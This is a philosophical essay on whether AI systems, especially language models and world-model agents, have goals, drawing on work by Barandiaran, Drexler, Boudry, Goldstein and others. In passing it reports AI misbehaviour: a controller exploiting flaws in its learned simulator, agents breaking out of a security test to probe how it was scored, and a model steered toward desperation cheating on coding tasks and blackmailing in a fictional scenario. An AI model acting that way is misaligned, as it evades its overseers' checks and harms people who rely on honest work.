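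In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent in a simulation of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs and the player has to stay alive. They recorded a program making random moves in the game, trained one network to predict what would happen next, and let a second network, the controller, practise entirely within those predictions. Then they put the controller into the actual game.

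At first the controller exploited a flaw in its practice world by moving in ways that kept the predicted monsters from ever completing a fireball. When the researchers allowed very little randomness in the predictions, it survived for an average of 2,086 steps out of a possible 2,100 in practice, but only 193 in the game, slightly fewer than the 210 averaged by random moves. With more randomness, the exploit stopped working. The controller then averaged 918 steps in practice and 1,092 in the game, well above the 750 that counted as solving the game.

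Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap applied the idea on a larger scale in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). Their system, Dreamer 4, learned a world model of Minecraft from recordings of people playing, and practised inside that model without playing the game. When it was then tested in the game, it found diamonds in 0.7% of its attempts. That rate is low, but finding a diamond takes thousands of actions in the right order.

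Both systems depended on recordings of the game, so the game had shaped them indirectly. The cheating controller is a stranger case because it had become very good at exploiting something that existed only in its own world model.

Programmers could go further and fill a world model with randomly chosen rules and rewards, so that it corresponded to no other world, and train a controller only there. Whether this would produce a being whose goals had never had an external object depends on where the being's boundary lies. If the controller alone is the system, the world model is its environment and provides its external objects. If the system includes the world model, it has no external objects, but it has also never interacted with an environment, so Butlin's account gives no reason to think it has goals.

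## The language model, with and without tools

A controller trained only in a randomly generated world would have no history with any other world. A language model has a long but second-hand history with ours. The people who wrote its training text drank water, paid for it and complained about it, but the model has never touched it. None of the earlier cases had so much indirect contact with the world and so little direct contact.

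### How a model writes a reply

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result.

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) use the phrase "Elephants don't play" to explain how a language model is trained. A new model starts with random numbers, so it might rate "purple" as the most likely next word. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the actual next word, "chess", and adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the error. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from about 200 billion words. Reading that many at 200 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take over 5,000 years.

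In a second stage, developers train the model on its own replies. People or other programs score these replies, and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. In the first stage, the model learns as AlexNet did, from right answers that the training program supplies. In the second, each token it writes changes the text it has to continue, and the score may come only at the end, as in the row of five squares. On Butlin's account of agency, a model that has gone through only the first stage has no goals, but one that has gone through both may have some.

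### Four conditions

The model does nothing between prompts, and its stored numbers contain no trace of the last conversation. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. When a user writes again, the program sends the model the earlier conversation along with the new message.

A model might have standing wants even though it isn't willing anything while idle. A woman in dreamless sleep isn't willing anything either, but we still say that she wants to move house because of what she does when she is awake.

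It is also unclear what is idle while a user is at lunch. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) reports Chalmers's list of things that a user might be talking to, which includes the model, the hardware running it, a "thread" tied to one conversation's memory, and a "virtual instance" that can last across conversations. The thread is idle during lunch, but the model probably isn't, because the same stored numbers may be producing answers for thousands of other users.

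Now suppose the thirsty woman tells a model that her taps are dry and asks what to do. Her message triggers the reply, but the model then keeps writing without any further outside trigger, even if she has left the room. The counterfactual reading holds only for what she sends. The reply would have been different if she had said that only the hot tap was dry. But if the water comes back on while the model is writing, the reply continues as before, like a snake's strike after the frog has jumped. The reply is about her real taps and water company, but the model would have written the same thing if she had made the story up.

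Programmers can also take the user out of the exchange. A short program sends each reply back to the model as its next message, or passes it to a second copy, which answers. Once started, the loop needs only electricity from outside. If we treat one copy as the system, the other is an external object that keeps triggering new replies, but if we treat the pair as the system, it has no external object and nothing outside it triggers the replies.

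When a language model runs in a loop, its errors build up. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine a system that gets a cake recipe 98% right and still puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each of 50 steps has a 98% chance of going right, the chance that all of them do is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The model can reread its own text to look for mistakes, but nothing in the loop checks the cake itself.

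Tools, however, can couple a model to outside events. A tool is a program, such as a web browser or an email client, that the model operates by writing commands. The woman could ask a model with both to watch the water company's website and email her when the supply is back. If the engineers finish early, the page changes and the model emails her sooner. Agents that companies deployed in 2026 act on live outside systems, so coupling now depends on how people deploy a model as well as on the model itself.

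If we assume for now that a model's states are about anything at all, the four conditions compare as follows:

| Condition | Directedness | Externality | Causal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between prompts | No current state to test | No current state to test | Formative, for any standing wants |
| During one reply | Met | Met if the things the user describes exist | Formative; triggering at the start; counterfactual for the prompt only |
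| In a loop | Met | Met by the other copy, if it counts as outside | Formative; the others only between copies |
| With tools | Met | Often met, by files, web pages and people | All three readings |

### Goals from somebody else

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents in any of these setups. They apply the enactive definition, under which an agent produces itself, has norms that come from its own need to survive, and is the source of its activity. A model doesn't make or maintain itself, and its hardware works the same way whatever it is processing. Engineers chose the error that training reduces, and the model risks nothing by failing. Whether the model is the source of its activity is less clear. A prompt starts the model down a fixed path, but loops and tools let it change the path as it goes.

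On this view, more contact with the world brings a model closer to meeting the third condition but not the other two. A model with tools could have plenty of external objects and still have no goals of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros say its behaviour is only "purpose-structured". Its instructions for fixing a tap come in a sensible order because plumbers, who do have purposes, wrote such instructions first.

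As evidence that anyone can check, they say that models can often find errors in their earlier output when asked, but never "realize" their mistakes unprompted. This was a fair description of early chatbots. In 2025, however, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that had learned through rewards for correct answers to interrupt its working, write "wait" and go back over a step without being prompted to.

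Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, would ask whether such a model gives up a claim *because* it was mistaken or merely changes state in response to new input. This distinction is clear in people, who can defend a claim a week later, but harder to apply to a model that writes 7 × 8 = 54, corrects this to 56 and uses 56 afterwards. The correction depends on the error and improves the answer, so a critic has to say what is still missing. Rousse's answer would be a standpoint and commitments that last, which a model without memory does seem to lack.

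The enactive argument is weakest where it moves from self-maintenance to wanting. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a nurse looking after a patient. They are right that the nurse's care isn't the patient's action, but the patient can still want to go home while others keep him alive. They could reply that his body is still producing itself, with help. But they also allow that a person's habits can form an identity with norms beyond biological survival. If so, a machine whose past behaviour shaped its later behaviour might have norms of its own without a metabolism.

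Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose a definition of agency that requires neither life nor consciousness and that such a machine could meet. An agent's actions and goals must depend on what it has learned individually, how it can act, and its external environment, and its actions must change these in turn. They conclude that the language models of the time were not agents, but that a model with a long-term memory and scientific tools might become one. Single-celled organisms don't qualify, because their reactions depend on the kind of organism they are and not on individual experience. Barandiaran and Almendros treat the bacterium as a standard example of an agent, so the two definitions differ on bacteria even though both stress an agent's relation to its environment.

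In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) makes the broader claim that no algorithm has goals of its own. An organism's first goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal. If an algorithm acts at all, it acts on behalf of whoever supplied its instructions, data and objectives.

But a goal can come from someone else and still belong to the person who pursues it. A waiter brings soup because a customer ordered it, and he intends to bring it. Jaeger could answer that the waiter takes orders because of goals of his own, such as earning a living, while a model has no deeper goals that explain why it follows instructions. This is a good answer, but the waiter's deeper goals also came from outside him, through evolution and his upbringing. The remaining difference is that engineers intended the model to have certain goals, while evolution intended nothing. It isn't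 obvious why that should make a goal less one's own, since herding seems to be a sheepdog's own goal even though breeders intended the dog to have it.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat the source of goals as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities, including representation, planning, learning and autonomy, and count even a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner as agents, though with low levels of these capacities. People set most of the goals for present AI systems, which choose only sub-goals and plans. Chai and Railton say this is true "for now" and that the idea of agency does not require it.

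Jaeger also argues that an algorithm lives in a "small world", in which everything is already well-defined data. This fits a model that only completes text, but it fits a model with a browser less well, because nobody has decided in advance what will be on the water company's page tomorrow. The fact that the page reaches the model as formatted tokens doesn't show that the model deals only with tokens, since everything that reaches a brain arrives as nerve impulses and we don't conclude that brains deal only with impulses.

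### Selection without survival

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Eric Drexler (2025), an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, contrasts machine learning with evolution. Evolution selects whole organisms, and those that fail to preserve themselves leave no descendants. Machine learning selects parameters, designs and training methods for how well they do a task. A system's survival is not part of that objective, so Drexler sees no reason for training to produce a drive to survive. He adds that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play. He thinks training instead produces "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or role.

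This is a good argument against expecting machines to have animal drives by default, but it doesn't support the title, since there are many things to want besides survival. In an online discussion called *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, one participant objects to a similar move. The question was whether a system could do something without wanting anything at all, and the reply changed the question to whether it could do so without wanting some particular thing.

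Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, which breeders selected to be useful and pleasing. The comparison helps his case against survival drives, but dogs still want many things, and many of those wants concern people. He could reply that breeders only redirected wants that wolves already had, whereas training starts with random numbers. But training soon encodes patterns from human writing in those numbers, including patterns of people pursuing things, and Drexler himself warns that models can reproduce these when the context calls for it.

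In January 2026 he revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. The new version states that AI systems can and do exhibit goal-directed behaviour, but denies that survival drives emerge by default. This position is easier to defend, and it leaves open whether a model has a genuine goal while carrying out a task.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry relies on Drexler's argument. He distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which come with a sense of self and an impulse to stay alive, from the narrow, context-dependent targets of programs. He says that language models have only such targets and that, without a request, they will do nothing indefinitely. He also denies that they really deceive anyone, because their future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception works.

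Propagation seems to be the wrong test of whether an individual has goals. Mules are almost always sterile, so getting hay doesn't help them propagate, but they still want it. Boudry could reply that the mule inherited its drives from animals that did reproduce. But then the requirement is about how a creature's drives were formed, and he needs to explain why natural selection can give a creature goals and training can't.

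Two of Boudry's readers replied by citing an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. They were pursuing a sub-goal that nobody had assigned, and they got past barriers that people had put in their way. Like the torpedo that turns on its own ship, they were goal-directed in a way that their makers hadn't intended. The incident doesn't show that a model will start acting without a task, because these agents had been given one. It also leaves open whether the goal was genuinely theirs, and Boudry can still deny that it was.

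### A party in a simulated town

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue the other side in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They ask whether a language model has internal representations and whether it has stable dispositions to act on them. They conclude that it does have internal representations under several theories of representation, including those based on information, causation and function.

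Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which players place and flip discs on a grid. They could work out which discs were where from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to correspond to a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position. So the model had learned something that stood for the board.

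Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about the second question because they find the evidence inconclusive. A desire should lead to similar choices across different situations, but a model's choices can change with the wording of a question.

Barandiaran and Almendros accept that someone who identifies the mind with reasoning over representations will find it hard to deny that language models are agents. A person who takes an umbrella because a newspaper forecasts rain hasn't seen the rain, and a model can draw the same conclusion from the same forecast and tell you to take the umbrella. But drawing the conclusion isn't the same as minding getting wet, a gap McShea pointed to with the charging bear. Representations help to show that a model's states are about something, as directedness requires, but showing that the model wants something also requires a state that makes some outcomes count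 as better than others for it.

Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini look for such states in language agents, programs that combine a model with a written memory and a procedure for planning. Their main example is a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each of its 25 characters had a file of memories in ordinary English. The program retrieved the relevant memories, prompted the model to draw conclusions and make plans from them, and stored the results in the same file. The researchers gave one character, Isabella Rodriguez, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at her café. She invited others, who passed the news on, and five of the twelve she had invited turned up.

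According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the sentences in such a file play the roles of beliefs and desires. The entry about the party leads to plans, the plans lead to invitations, and new information changes the plans. They argue that such agents might have wellbeing, since some theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies one's desires.

One objection is that the entry only tells the model which character to write. The model predicts what a café owner planning a party would do, as a novelist might, and a novelist doesn't want her characters' parties to succeed. But the novelist does want other things, such as to finish the chapter. If the model wants nothing, the entry in the file is the only thing that keeps the whole system working towards the party. A critic then has to say either that the whole program has the goal or that nobody does. The thermostat gives some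 reason to take the second option seriously, since the number on its dial also controls what the system does.

Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, distinguishes two ways of approaching such disputes. One starts with clear examples of agents, finds out how they are built, and looks for the same organisation elsewhere. The other considers only behaviour. Isabella's behaviour makes her a good candidate for agency under the second approach. Under the first, whether she qualifies depends on which feature of animals one thinks matters, because Park's program has something like memory and planning but nothing like hunger.

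The party also tests the externality requirement. It existed only as data, and it didn't exist at all when "Isabella" began to plan it. A wedding in a real town also doesn't exist yet when people begin to plan it.

### Words that other people used first

All of these arguments assume that a model's words can be about things. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller doubted this in 2020. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable and listens to messages between two castaways on separate islands. It learns the patterns so well that it can cut the cable and answer in place of one castaway. The other castaway writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never encountered bears or sticks, so it can't give useful help.

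Later models weaken this example, because they give quite good advice about bears. Bender and Koller could reply that enough training text will simply include advice about bears, and that good advice still doesn't connect the word "bear" to any animal. Jaeger takes this position too, holding that a model infers the "meaning" of a word only from its relations to other words.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen disagree in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), drawing on the externalism of Putnam and others. Suppose a man at a party says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. He has never met Peano, and his only belief about him is false, since Kurt Gödel proved it. He has still said something about Peano, because he picked up the name from people who had picked it up from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, they would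 not have said anything about anyone.

The words in a model's training text have such chains behind them. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this makes the model more like the man at the party than the ants. If someone had generated the same strings of letters by chance, the text would have no such history, even though the model would learn exactly the same numbers from it.

The strongest reply is that the man *intends* to use the name as others do. On one well-known view of names, that intention connects his use to theirs, and a parrot that repeats "Peano" refers to nobody. If a model needs intentions before its words can refer, we can't use reference to show that it has them. Mandelkern and Linzen can say that people rarely form such an intention consciously, and that taking part in a practice may be enough. Unlike a parrot, a model uses the name systematically. The dispute is then about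 how much an ordinary speaker's intention involves beyond such use.

If they are right, the model's history helps give its words external objects before it has any tools. Its reply to the woman's question about her taps is about actual water because the model learned the word from people who used it for that liquid. This is an unusually indirect formative dependence. But referring to something doesn't entail wanting it. The sentence "I want a glass of water" on a language-school worksheet refers to water, even though the worksheet has no desire for it.

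### With nothing to do

Boudry's claim that a model without a request does nothing is true of a model that isn't running. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Stefan Szeider tested a slightly different case, in which models ran in a loop with a lasting memory and no outside task. The program kept running the model and giving it back the notes it had written. He made 18 such runs with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google.

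The models didn't stop, and their behavior fell into three patterns. Some set up projects and worked on them over many cycles, some devised methods for studying their own thinking, and others wrote philosophical reflections on their own nature. Some models followed the same pattern in every run, so the pattern depended on the model and not just on chance.

Anthropic reported a similar test in the system card it published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Two copies of the model wrote to each other after a short opening message that left the subject to them. In 90 to 100% of these conversations, they soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. Most then moved on to gratitude and cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words or emojis, and sometimes ended in near silence. Anthropic said it hadn't intentionally trained the model to do this, and called the pattern a "spiritual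 bliss" attractor.

These results count against the triggering reading as a condition on *activity*, because the copies kept going with no new input from outside the pair. They are weaker evidence of wanting. The loop makes the model produce something every time, so continuing to write is not a choice. A person who had to speak without stopping would also end up with some favourite subject. Models also learn from text that includes a lot of fiction and philosophy about conscious machines.

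The word "attractor" is another reason for caution, since a marble in a bowl has one too. In some other tests, Anthropic found that about 13% of conversations also drifted into the blissful state within 50 turns, even though the model had a specific task or role. That is a kind of plasticity, but the marble has it too. Stronger evidence would be a model passing up something else to get back to the subject, or finding a new route when someone blocked the usual one.

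If models' words are about anything, the conversations have intentional objects, since the copies discuss consciousness and each other. When one copy sends the other a blank message, it is much harder to say what the exchange is about, so the last stage resembles the man who wakes full of dread about nothing.

### A rhyme planned in advance

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it is working towards something. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line was about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model's second line compared his hunger to a starving rabbit's.

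The researchers found activity representing "rabbit", a rhyme for the end of the second line, before the model had written the first word of that line. If the model planned only one word ahead, this activity would have appeared only near the end of the line. When they suppressed it, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activity representing "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though that word doesn't rhyme.

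So a state inside the model represented a word that wasn't on the page yet and influenced the words leading up to it. This is about as clear a case of directedness without an external object as any in the literature, since there was no rabbit, and no rhyme until the line was finished. The switch to "habit" also suggests that the model was aiming for a rhyme rather than that particular word. In Quine's terms, it was seeking relief from rhymelessness.

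One could also describe the model's goal as finishing the couplet or pleasing the reader. Rajcic and Søgaard see this as a general problem for attempts to find goals inside models. Xu and Rivera trained a program to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether the model had learned from frequent feedback or occasional rewards, and they took learning from occasional rewards as a sign of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that no such measurement can separate a goal from a more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match and winning it in under an hour. Interventions like the one on "rabbit" help more than measurement alone because they show what the model does when one way of reaching a goal is blocked. This rules out some possible goals but still leaves more than one.

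Whether a language model has feelings is a harder question. In 2026 Anthropic researchers reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains patterns of activity corresponding to emotion concepts such as fear, calm and desperation. They found the patterns by having the model write stories about characters with these emotions. The pattern for fear grew stronger when a user described taking a more dangerous dose of a painkiller, even though the rest of the message stayed much the same. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model became more likely to cheat on programming tasks and to blackmail someone in a fictional office scenario.

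The pattern's response to the dose fits Kenny's idea of a formal object, because it tracks danger rather than just the name of a drug. But someone reading about an overdose can recognise that it is frightening without being afraid. The same patterns are active when the model writes about a character's fear, so they may represent the concept of fear without being fear. Their effect on behaviour slightly weakens this reading, since merely thinking about desperation doesn't usually make a person cheat.

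Strengthening the pattern directly is much like switching on the electrode in the cingulate patients. The researchers caused the state from outside, but it wasn't about them, and nothing in the task had become more desperate. If the state was a feeling at all, it may have had no object. If it was only a disposition to behave as desperate people do, directedness doesn't apply, because a disposition need not be about anything.

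### Would a connection to the world make it conscious?

Whether these patterns could be feelings depends on whether a language model can be conscious, which on some theories depends on how it relates to its surroundings. Chandaria and colleagues sort theories of consciousness into five levels, according to what kind of description matters on each theory: behaviour, computation, the system's internal causal structure, the organism, or the organism together with its environment. They propose indicators for each level. Evidence at the fifth level has to be relational, since it concerns how a system and its environment are organised together.

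They then combine the indicators with how much one trusts each kind of theory. The probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They stress that this range shows how sensitive the answer is to assumptions and isn't an empirical estimate. The result depends about as much on which level one thinks matters as on how one interprets the evidence.

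The effect of tools depends on the level. Someone who thinks computation is what matters should give the same answer for a model reading a real web page and one reading a perfect fake, because the computation is the same. Someone who favours the fifth level can treat the two cases differently. But a browser supplies only the environment, and theories at this level usually start from a living body that has to keep itself going. Their supporters will probably say, as Barandiaran and Almendros do about agency, that the model was never an organism. For them, adding an email account should raise the probability very little.
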